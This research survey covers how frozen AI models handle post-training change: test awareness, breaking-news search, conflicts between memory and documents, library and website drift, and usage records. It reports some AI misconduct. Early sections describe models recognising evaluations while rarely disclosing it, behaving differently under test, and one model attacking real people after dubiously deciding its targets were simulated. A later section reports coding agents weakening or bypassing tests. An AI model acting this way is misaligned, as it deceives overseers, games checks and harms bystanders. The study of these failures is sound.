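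Much of this awareness may not appear in a model's written reasoning. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who counted only the disclosures would have thought the newer model was less aware of being tested.

Evidence is mixed on whether recognizing a test changes how a model behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that gave models a chance to cheat and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. This was a quick study of one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

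Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Correct and incorrect descriptions of what the evaluation measured both changed its success rate substantially, but in opposite directions. For these models, a wrong guess about a test's purpose may matter more than knowing that they are being tested.

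Mistaking reality for a test can also lead to serious harm. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Its reasoning that the targets were simulated may therefore have been partly an excuse, and removing the signs of a test might not have prevented the attack.

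Developers don't always report whether awareness of being tested makes a model behave better or worse. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, evidence from inside the model linked this awareness to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse than those the model would otherwise have made.

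One way around the problem is to test with real conversations. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labeled only 5.1% of these conversations as tests, about the same rate as in real use. In 13 cases, the rate of some forbidden kind of content later changed by at least half. The replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, while tests made of especially difficult prompts did so in 7.

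This also removes some of the need to guess other cues, because real conversations contain whatever their users wrote. Rare cues remain a problem. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a million replayed ones. They also warn that world events, new tools and seasonal habits change what users write, so replaying conversations from 2026 may poorly predict how a frozen model will behave in 2028.

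## Tests in which a model's memory contradicts newer documents

World events change what users ask and make some of the knowledge stored in a model's weights wrong. Most chatbots can now compensate by retrieving documents, usually through a web search, and adding them to the model's input.

A system with a search tool makes three decisions that affect whether its answer is up to date: whether to search, what to fetch, and whether to rely on the documents or the model's memory when they conflict. If it gets each one right 90% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, it will get all three right only about 73% of the time. Users usually can't tell from an outdated answer which decision went wrong.

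### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

US forces captured Maduro early on January 3, 2026. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, WIRED asked the free versions of four AI services, "Why did the United States invade Venezuela and capture its leader Nicolás Maduro?" Accurate news was already online, including an Associated Press report by Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) time-stamped 8:35 that morning.

According to WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, Gemini confirmed the attack and cited 15 sources. Claude first answered that the attack "hasn't happened as of my knowledge cutoff in January 2025," then searched the web and summarized the morning's events. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and suggested that sensational headlines had confused the user. The AI search service Perplexity answered that no credible reporting supported the question's premise.

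ChatGPT's training cutoff explains why its memory was wrong, but not why it relied on that memory. WIRED called the wrong answer "expected behavior" because the training data of the ChatGPT version WIRED used ended on September 30, 2024. The training data for Claude and Gemini also ended well before the capture, yet both answered correctly.

The Tow Center, a journalism research center at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5 and got a correct answer based on a web search. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) calls the failure a product defect because AI companies advertise search as the way their products stay current.

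The Tow Center's explanation is more convincing than WIRED's, but its test doesn't prove that explanation. By January 5 there was far more news coverage, and OpenAI might have changed something other than the weights. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after WIRED did and said OpenAI had apparently already patched the problem (Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*). A reader commenting on Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* also reported up-to-date answers from ChatGPT that afternoon.

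Chance could also explain the difference. If ChatGPT searched for 80% of such questions, it would still answer one in five from memory, and WIRED could have received one of those answers. Testers could check this by asking the question many times on each day and recording which answers involved a search.

Perplexity's error had a different cause. A spokesperson told WIRED that the system had classified the question as "likely fraud" and sent it to a lower-tier model. The question's implausibility may therefore have affected the answer before any language model began writing it.

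### When systems decide to search

Whether a model searches depends partly on the outdated memory that the search is supposed to correct. Training data from 2024 contains plenty of text describing Maduro as president and gives a model no particular reason to doubt it. If the model also treats 2024 as the current year, it has even less reason to check.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested this decision with 400 multiple-choice questions. Half covered general knowledge, such as which agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms. The other half came from news published on November 17 and 18, 2025, after the models' training data ended. One of these was about which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi.

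GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the general ones. Mistral Small searched on 20% of the news questions, although it got 38 of 39 right when it did. On many of the others, it answered that it didn't have enough information instead of searching for it. Mistral Small and Grok 4 Fast had the same instruction to search only for current information or obscure facts, but Grok 4 Fast searched far more often.

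About 58% of the news questions contained a clue that they were about something recent, such as a year or the word "latest." Each system's score was the share of questions on which it searched and answered correctly, minus the share on which it wrongly failed to search. For GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast, this score was about 0.84 on questions with a clue and 0.57 on those without. The questions without clues may also have been harder to answer after a search, which would lower the score.

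WIRED's question about Maduro contained none of these clues. It mentioned no date, and the only sign that the event was recent was the event itself, which wasn't in the models' training data.

### What the search finds

A system that searches may still not find the right answer. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested models on 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' cutoffs, such as who runs a certain company. The published results are from August 2026, when the version of GPT-5 tested was a year old. Each model could search at most twice per question. For comparison, a simple program always searched Google and gave the same model a summary of the top two results.

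| Model | Searched | Correct with its own search tool | Correct with the Google program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 66.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 60.8% | 85.3% |

No model answered any of these questions correctly when it didn't search. These missed searches account for 18% to 40% of errors, depending on the model, and the rest happened after a search. Kale examined a sample of the errors made after a search and found that most came from badly worded searches or from outdated or otherwise inadequate sources. The model had found the right information but failed to use it in only 7% to 16% of the sample.

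The Google program raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points or more without changing the weights. Part of the gain came from always searching, and part may have come from Google returning better results than the built-in tools. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* similarly reports that giving models carefully selected evidence was the key to better fact-checking, and that built-in web search was not enough.

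In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) found the same bottleneck in breaking news. In February 2026 they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day in six languages. Four got more than 90% right, led by Gemini 3 Flash with 95.6%, while GPT-5 got 85.0%. About 71.5% of all errors occurred because the chatbot found nothing useful or found a related source with different details. For example, a BBC article in Hindi reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but chatbots found English sources that put the share at 10% to 12%.

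Only 8.2% of the errors came from a chatbot overriding the evidence it had found with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs. The share was 21.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, although that model made few errors overall.

Suzgun and colleagues stated the date in every question, which gave the chatbots a strong reason to search. The test therefore provides little evidence about how chatbots decide whether to search, the step that probably failed on January 3. The multiple-choice format also made the test easier. When the researchers removed the answer options in a one-day check, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points.

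### Experiments that set a document against memory

To study whether a model relies on its memory or on a document that contradicts it, researchers first ask a question and record the model's answer from memory. Then they ask it again with a passage that gives a different answer, and count how often the model switches.

Early results seemed to conflict. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues, in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2024), used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models switched to that answer about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the gap to the quality of the passages. If only a name changes, the remaining details still fit the original answer, and the model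 can detect the mismatch.

In *ClashEval*, another 2024 experiment, Wu and colleagues varied how wrong the passage was. The further the passage's answer was from the truth, the less likely models were to accept it.

Jeripity Venkata tested newer models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a certain film. When a false sentence came just before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. The rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the model had already given its own answer and the next message introduced the same sentence as a new source that disagreed.

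Models' answers also changed less often for well-known facts than for obscure ones. In the version with an earlier answer, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence for 84.6% of the most obscure subjects and 53.8% of the most famous. This is a problem for an out-of-date model, because facts about who holds major offices are among the best known in its training data and are also bound to change.

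A user who writes a statement and then asks a question about it may well want an answer based on the statement, so these rates don't necessarily show gullibility. When the models were prompted to use their own knowledge instead, the share of answers that followed the false sentence dropped to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model.

Researchers have also looked for the parts of the network that determine which answer a model gives in such conflicts. Some attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another, mainly promote the remembered answer, and others mainly promote the one in the document. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work showing that heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, so adjusting a single head may not reliably make a model favor either source.

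### Documents that are right

Most of these experiments use false documents, but a frozen model often needs to accept true ones. According to *BlindToChange* (2026), researchers who used real corrective documents in 2024 found that models updated their answers more often than earlier experiments had suggested. The models were less likely to update when the document also contained the old answer. News about a change of leader often contains both the old and new answers. For example, a report that Delcy Rodríguez has become interim president of Venezuela will usually mention Maduro.

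Search results can also contradict each other. *BlindToChange* describes another experiment, HoH, in which outdated documents made answers worse even when the current document was among the results. The longer a fact was true, the more old pages still state it.

Models may also be most resistant to updates about facts that change regularly, where they need updates most. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that altered passages changed models' answers less for such facts than for facts that never change. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when comparing subjects by how often editors had revised their entries in the database Wikidata. However, that experiment covered mostly permanent facts, such as a film's director, so the revisions rarely meant that the fact itself had changed.

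A model's memory can contain both an outdated answer and a newer one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four open-weight models on facts for which they could demonstrably produce the newer answer. The models still gave the outdated answer by default in 4.1% to 10.3% of cases. A later training cutoff therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will use the latest information it learned.

A model can help the user by pointing out that its sources disagree, whichever one it follows. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found that Gemini and two open-weight models noted conflicts substantially more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. Claude did the reverse, and GPT-5.4 flagged conflicts most often overall. The models gave the fewest warnings on the dataset that misled them most, a set of psychology questions with very plausible false evidence.

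### The cost of trusting either source

A model that always trusted documents would accept any falsehood in its search results, while one that always trusted its memory would never learn about events after its cutoff. Chatbot developers have traded one problem for the other. NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, found that leading chatbots repeated false claims twice as often in August 2025 as a year earlier, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). During that year, developers had given the chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions.

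The rate at which chatbots spread falsehoods reached 35%, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi explained that the chatbots had once cited their knowledge cutoffs but now searched the web, where Russian and other propagandists had planted false stories.

Models from the same company can reject true premises and accept false ones. In January 2026, ChatGPT rejected a true premise about Maduro. In February, Suzgun and colleagues changed a detail in questions about real news, for example by crediting a figure to the wrong organization. GPT-5 accepted 64% of these false premises, and Gemini 3 Pro accepted 20%. Making ChatGPT more willing to accept what users tell it would have helped with the question about Maduro but made it worse at rejecting false premises.

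The best balance between trusting documents and trusting memory also changes as a frozen model ages. Suppose the document is right in 50% of conflicts soon after release and in 80% two years later, because more of the model's memory is out of date. A model that always followed the document would be right equally often, while one that always relied on its memory would be right in at most 50% of conflicts at first and at most 20% later. A level of skepticism toward documents that worked well in tests before release could therefore be too high two years later, unless planted falsehoods had also become more common.

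### Why a surprising event resembles a hoax

A model that has never come across a news event has to judge reports of it partly by how plausible they seem. Suppose a model's training data implies a 1 in 10,000 chance that the United States has captured Maduro, and a user asks why it happened. The question is some evidence that the capture took place, because more people would ask if it had. If the question is 200 times as likely in that case, the probability rises to about 2%, so a hoax or a misunderstanding is still a much better explanation.

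If the model now finds a report from a major news agency, and such a report is 1,000 times as likely if the capture happened as if it didn't, the probability that it happened rises to 95%. So the model can reasonably doubt the question at first, but it is a mistake to deny the event confidently without looking for the report.

A model can find the report and still think the capture probably isn't real. If it treats the report as only 10 times as likely to appear when the capture is real as when it isn't, perhaps because it suspects the page is fake, the probability it gives the capture rises to only about 17%. Something like this may have happened when Gemini 3 Pro described real search results as simulated.

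Fake evidence can also circulate about a real event. EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* describes fake photographs that spread online after the capture, before the US government had released any official pictures of Maduro in custody. A system that checked those photographs could correctly identify them as fake and then wrongly conclude that the capture had not happened.

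*Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos* (2026) gives examples of this kind of error from a system that judges news videos. One of its models labeled a real construction accident as fake because it rated the injury "highly improbable." Another model, which searched for evidence, treated a lack of reports as proof that an event hadn't happened. That works for a video claiming that an asteroid has hit the moon, which news outlets everywhere would cover, but much less well for a local accident or an event from an hour ago.

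People remembered the news about Maduro after it first surprised them, but a frozen model without memory of earlier chats assigns it the same low probability at the start of every conversation, even a year later. Each year after the cutoff also brings more developments that would have seemed unlikely beforehand.

### What search leaves unchanged

Search can supply a missing fact, but the model must still work out what follows from it. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* reports that, in a 2025 study of chatbots and news, Microsoft's Copilot correctly gave the date of Pope Francis's death but still described him as the current pope.

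Many requests depend on facts that the user doesn't ask about. Someone who asks for a letter to President Maduro about oil exports isn't asking who the president is, so a system may not search for that information. Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* describes a conversation about American foreign policy in which the blogger mentioned Maduro's capture in passing. The chatbot insisted that Maduro was in Caracas and still president. This is a single anecdote, but experiments have found similar failures.

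*STALE* (2026) tested whether systems detect when stored information about a user is out of date. They could often identify an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but went along with requests that assumed it was still true. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. *BlindToChange* describes a similar result for facts in a model's own memory. Models that had memorized an update could state it, but still failed questions whose answers depended on it.

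A test that asks only direct questions about recent events can make a system look more up to date than it is. Testers could pair each direct question with a task that depends on the same fact. For example, they could ask who leads Venezuela in one conversation and request a letter to the country's president in another.

### Whether the failure became rarer in 2026

Chatbots handle breaking news better than they did in 2024. In the hour after President Biden withdrew from the election that July, almost all popular chatbots denied it or declined to answer, according to the Benton Institute's *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots*. When WIRED tested four services in January 2026, two answered correctly within hours of a news event.

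The evidence for improvement during 2026 is much weaker. Suzgun and colleagues repeated their multiple-choice test for one day in April, using new questions and the same six models. Accuracy was 86.9%, compared with an average of 88.1% in February. Kale's best result in August was 71.4%, but it may be lower just because the test was harder. Its questions gave no date and required an exact answer, with no options to choose from.

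NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that summer with 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. Huo's *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines. But a system that rejected every surprising claim would also do well on such questions, so the result doesn't show whether chatbots had become better at accepting surprising but true news.

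In the same month, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had repeated false claims both before and after it published corrections. In those cases, an accurate page on the web wasn't enough to fix the models' answers.

Testers could get a clearer measure by asking the same frozen model about new events every month, without stating the date, and mixing in equally surprising false stories. If they also recorded whether the model searched, they could tell whether fewer denials came from better decisions about when to search or from a greater tendency to accept whatever the user wrote.

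## Tests on software that has changed since training

Software is unusually well suited to measuring how a changing world affects a frozen model. Every release has a version number and a date, its release notes list most of the changes, and testers can check whether a model's code runs. They can also reinstall an old version years later and run the same code on the old and new versions, so the task stays the same while the version changes. A lower score on new LiveCodeBench problems, by contrast, may only mean that the contests got harder.

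Most of these tests use libraries, collections of ready-made functions that programmers call from their own code. For example, the maintainers of the machine-learning library PyTorch have twice renamed the function that finds the best fit to a set of data. It was `torch.gels` until August 2019, then `torch.lstsq`, and has been `torch.linalg.lstsq` since June 2021. Maintainers usually deprecate an old function before they remove it. A deprecated function still runs, but the maintainers advise against using it. A model that learned from code written in 2020 may write `torch.lstsq(B, A)`, which still worked in 2021 but gives an error in current versions of PyTorch because the maintainers have removed the function.

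### Old names and new versions

*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models write deprecated calls. The study collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries. Seven models then continued 28,125 pieces of real code, each cut off just before one of these functions appeared. When a model used either function of the pair, it chose the deprecated one 25% to 38% of the time. The rate was 70% to 90% if the original programmer had used the deprecated function, but only 9% to 18% if the programmer had used the replacement. The same model could therefore write many more deprecated calls in an old codebase than in a new one.

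These models are old (the best known is GPT-3.5). Also, a deprecated call isn't always a mistake, since a project that runs an old version may need it. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) removes this ambiguity by stating the required version in each of its 328 problems and running the answers with that version. One problem asked for a chart made with version 0.13.0 of the seaborn library. GPT-4o mini wrote `sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw=1.5)`, but that version had deprecated the `bw` setting in favor of two others, and the answer failed with the message "bw parameter should not be used."

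The best models solved about half of the problems, led by OpenAI's o1 with 51.2%. The library versions date from 2014 to 2023, and most models had probably seen them in training. The failures therefore mostly show models mixing up versions from their training data, and the scores don't measure how quickly a model goes out of date.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. It compared functions that stayed the same across versions with functions that maintainers added, removed or altered. Each score below is an average over several tasks, such as choosing the right function and recalling its settings. The models worked without tools or extended reasoning.

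| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

The models did about equally well on unchanged functions in every version, but their scores on changed functions fell as the versions got newer. Larger Qwen models scored higher than smaller ones, but their scores fell just as fast. How close a version was to a model's training cutoff didn't explain the decline. Cipollone and colleagues attribute it to training on text that mixes many versions, with little to help the model tell them apart.

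Stating the version in the prompt made no measurable difference to accuracy, but describing what the function does raised it by 10 to 20 percentage points. The models could use information about the function, but a version number alone wasn't enough for them to recall it.

### Code that runs but does the wrong thing

Some changes don't cause an error. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026) gives an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Version 0.22 changed the default value of gamma, a setting that controls how far each training example's influence reaches. The old default was 1 divided by the number of input features, while the new one also divides by the variance of the data. With 10 features and a variance of 4, gamma falls from 0.1 to 0.025. Code that relies on the default still runs, but it may now produce a different classifier.

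*Who Broke Me?* (2026) gives another example, a chatbot plugin for voting on coffee shops. The plugin used `_.sample()` to pick three random venues. After a library upgrade, the function ignored the number and returned one venue, and the plugin stored an empty list. The project's tests happened to catch this, but their error messages didn't mention the library.

Silent failures matter more than crashes because they give neither programmers nor coding agents a reason to look for a problem. A programmer who sees a crash can fix it the same day, but a slightly wrong total can stay in a company's accounts for months. Cipollone and colleagues point out that a coding agent looks up documentation only when it recognizes a gap in its knowledge, and an old call that still runs gives it no sign of one.

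Ordinary testing often misses these failures too. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 73 tasks around documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite and listed possible repairs for each. A check that used only typical inputs accepted 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input, chosen from the release note to expose the change, cut this to 6.5%.

The extra input helped less when GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, wrote whole programs instead of choosing from the list. The model wrote few wrong programs, but the check still accepted 48% of the wrong programs that ran without errors, down from 71%. Real services have the same problem. In September 2026, Spotify reported that an automated library upgrade had passed its safety checks and then failed in use.

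A library version can also work and still be insecure. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks and asked them to state which version of each library to install. Among the tasks where a model named versions, 37% to 56% included at least one version with a publicly known security flaw. For example, version 41.0.3 of the `cryptography` library installs without warning but has seven known flaws.

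Between 72% and 91% of the flaws were public before the model's training cutoff, so most of this problem was there from the start. The models tended to recommend popular releases that were 9 to 31 months older than their cutoffs. But the risk can also grow after release, because researchers may find new flaws in a version that a frozen model still recommends. Telling the models to choose safe versions didn't help much, but giving them version information from an outside source did.

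### Redesigned websites and expired tasks

Agents that use websites face similar changes, but testing them is harder because changes to a site can also invalidate the test. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, rechecked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection published in 2023, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. For instance, a site might have removed a feature that a task needed.

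Suppose an agent completes 80% of the tasks in a test. If a quarter of the tasks later become impossible, its score falls to 60%, even though the agent hasn't changed and still completes 80% of the rest. Automatic grading can cause a similar drop. If a site changes its web addresses, a grader that checks for an old address will fail an agent that did the task correctly.

Xue and colleagues built a new test of 300 tasks on 136 live websites and had people judge the results. They plan to replace expired tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. OpenAI's Operator did best, with 61%, while reported scores on an older test, WebVoyager, had reached close to 90%. The older test was easier, so the gap doesn't mean that agents got worse over time. A simple program that only searched Google and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% of a sample from the new test.

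To find out whether a redesign makes an agent worse, testers need tasks that are still possible after the redesign. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) recreated an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six designs, mostly drawn from different periods of the web. The content and the 231 goals were the same in every design, and people succeeded 97.1% of the time in all six. A drop in an agent's score therefore couldn't come from tasks that had become impossible.

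The agents used small open-weight models, which did poorly overall. When one of them, Qwen-3 VL 8B, worked from screenshots with labeled buttons and links, it succeeded on 2.6% to 21.4% of tasks, depending on the design. When it read the page's underlying code instead, its success rate varied less, from 20.4% to 27.8%, probably because redesigns change a page's appearance more than its code.

Training on a single design made agents worse at handling other designs. After training on the oldest design, Qwen-3 4B succeeded on 23.0% of tasks in that design but only 9.7% in a typical modern one, down from 18.8% before training. Training on five designs raised its score on the sixth from 23.0% to 29.7%. Stronger models may handle redesigns much better, but the experiment shows that a redesign alone can make a frozen agent fail at tasks people still find easy.

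Temporary faults can also lower scores. *WAREX* (2025) adds network and website errors to existing tests and reports severe drops for agents that normally do well. In tests on live websites, network faults could be mistaken for a decline in the agent.

### How far agents can correct themselves

An agent can read the current documentation instead of relying on its memory, and it can run its code, see the error and fix the code. When Misra and colleagues showed models the error from a sample test and let them try again, GPT-4.1-mini's success on the hidden tests rose from 44% to 68%. Retrieved documentation raised GPT-4.1's score from 48.5% to 58.5%. However, the models improved more on the sample tests they could see than on the hidden ones, so some of the corrections fixed only the error the models were shown.

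Documentation also helps with changes made after a model's cutoff. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 older models information about 270 such changes. When the models had only a short note about the change and tried to follow it, 43% of their answers ran successfully. Full documentation raised this to 66%, and asking the models to reason first and then check their work raised it to about 74%. The models had the most trouble when the settings of a function they already knew had changed, perhaps because their memory of the old settings interfered.

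The benefits are smaller on whole projects. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents on 203 real library upgrades. The agents could read documentation, run code and work for up to an hour. The best, Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5, completed 49.3% of the upgrades. In one case, the maintainers had replaced `glob.sync` with `globSync`, and an agent had to update the import as well as the call. The upgrades in the test were harder than usual because the researchers chose only cases where a person had needed to change the project's own code.

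In more than a third of the failed runs, the agent updated some of the affected code and missed the rest. In nearly a third, the new code ran but behaved incorrectly. For example, one upgraded database component was supposed to report an error when a number grew too large, but two agents added code to keep the old behavior. That could be reasonable for a project that depends on it, but it failed the hidden test.

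Agents with access to documentation often don't read it. Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5 consulted outside documentation in 18 of the 203 runs, while Codex with the same model did so in 97, yet the two completed almost the same number of upgrades. Both inspected the installed library more often than they consulted outside documentation. Luo and colleagues then gave them a checklist for reading the documentation for the right version, finding all affected code and testing the result. The success rate rose from 49.3% to 56.7% for Copilot CLI and from 48.8% to 51.7% for Codex. The gain for Codex is only six upgrades and could be chance.

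An agent's memory can also affect what it looks up. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) found that in 24% of trials, agents never opened the library they were supposed to use. One model searched the library only for function names it expected, so it missed features it didn't remember. Similarly, an outdated model may see no reason to search the web.

Running the code can't reveal a silent failure unless the agent knows the right result. Asking the model to review its own work isn't reliable either. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models that had modernized old code approved about a third of the silent changes in behavior they had introduced. Some of the models correctly explained the distinction that their code got wrong.

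### New tools and new permissions

Current documentation can mislead even an agent that reads it. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes a car-listing service whose instructions gave the vehicle's condition as "used or new." The service also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars, but the instructions didn't mention it. When users asked for certified cars, the agents searched for "used" in all 23 attempts. They got no error and 21 plausible listings for the wrong cars. An earlier test of the same model with other tools would not reveal this problem.

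An agent with new permissions can learn from documentation how to delete a file or make a payment, but the documentation doesn't show whether the agent will do so only when it should. If the agent had only read access during testing, the tests include no cases in which it could have deleted anything. There is no overlap, in the sense used in the earlier theory, so reweighting the old results can't supply the missing evidence.

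The upgrade experiment gives a small example of what such a test would miss. To repair the projects, agents needed permission to edit files, which also let them edit the projects' tests. Luo and colleagues report that the agent weakened or bypassed tests in 71 of the 1,262 failed runs. A trial in which agents could only suggest changes would have shown whether they understood the upgrade, but not whether they would tamper with the tests when able to edit them.

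## Usage records: who uses a model and for what

Tests on news or old software measure how well a model handles one kind of request. Its overall failure rate also depends on how often people send each kind. The company running the service is best placed to count these requests, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published such counts since 2025. At both companies, the mix of users and tasks changed considerably within a year.

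### How providers study conversations that nobody reads

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message at random from each. Software removed personal details, and a language model then sorted the messages by topic, by what the user wanted and by whether they seemed related to paid work. The model also received up to ten earlier messages, because a message such as "10 more" is unclear on its own. No researcher read the sampled messages. To check the sorting, the team compared the model's labels with people's labels on conversations from WildChat, a public collection whose users had agreed to share them.

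A researcher gives Anthropic's tool a question, such as what type of guidance the user wants. Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample, and the researcher sees only the resulting categories and percentages. Three outside groups used the tool in spring 2026. They first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real conversations with Claude. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read those conversations.

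An error that stays the same from year to year may distort a trend only slightly. If a classifier always mistakes a tenth of coursework for paid work, the measured direction of change will usually still be right. But a new classifier or a reworded question can make the figures jump even when usage has not changed.

The sampling dates also affect what usage records show. Until 2026, each edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of usage reports, drew on a single week. For the latest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) sampled continuously and found that personal use rose from about 35% of chat conversations on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A test built from one week's conversations could easily miss the tax questions.

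### What the records leave out

Chatterji and colleagues excluded business and education accounts, logged-out users, deleted conversations, users who gave their age as under 18, and users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. OpenAI's later data, OpenAI Signals, has similar gaps. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) says that leaving out business accounts and the coding agent Codex probably makes technical work look rarer than it is.

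To protect privacy, OpenAI (2026) publishes figures only for groups above a minimum size and adds a little random noise to each figure. A small group with an unusually high risk may therefore never appear in the data.

Different companies' figures are hard to compare. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) shows that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each used a different model to classify conversations. Coding made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in Chatterji and colleagues' study, compared with 33% of work-related Claude conversations in Anthropic's first study. Much of that gap probably reflects different users, but Anthropic also counted only conversations that might involve a work task.

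Outsiders can't check the companies' figures. Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, which tries to fill this gap by pooling 24,521 conversations that users agreed to share. Public collections have their own distortions. In the version of WildChat that *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) examined, 39% of conversations began with one of a limited set of repeated templates, such as instructions for writing image prompts. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that 61.1% of WildChat's Australian conversations concerned work, nearly 24 percentage points above OpenAI's global figure.

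### How ChatGPT's users and their requests changed

Chatterji and colleagues found large changes in a single year.

| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Related to paid work | 47% | 27% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Practical guidance | about 29% | about 29% |
| Technical help, including coding | 12% | about 5% |
| Making or analyzing images and other media | 2% | just over 7% |

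Users sent about 213 million work messages a day in June 2024 and 716 million a year later, but other messages grew much faster, so work's share fell. A provider needs the shares to estimate its failure rate and the totals to plan for how many complaints to expect.

Chatterji and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the share of work use to changing habits within each group of users who had joined at the same time, rather than to new users. A provider that tracked only who was signing up would have missed most of the change. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also reports that, six months after joining, people had tried twice as many kinds of task as they had at the start.

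The user population changed as well. OpenAI doesn't ask about gender, so it infers gender from first names. In the months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, about 80% of active users with classifiable names had typically masculine ones. By June 2025 the figure was 48%, and a year later OpenAI reported that people with typically feminine names accounted for most usage.

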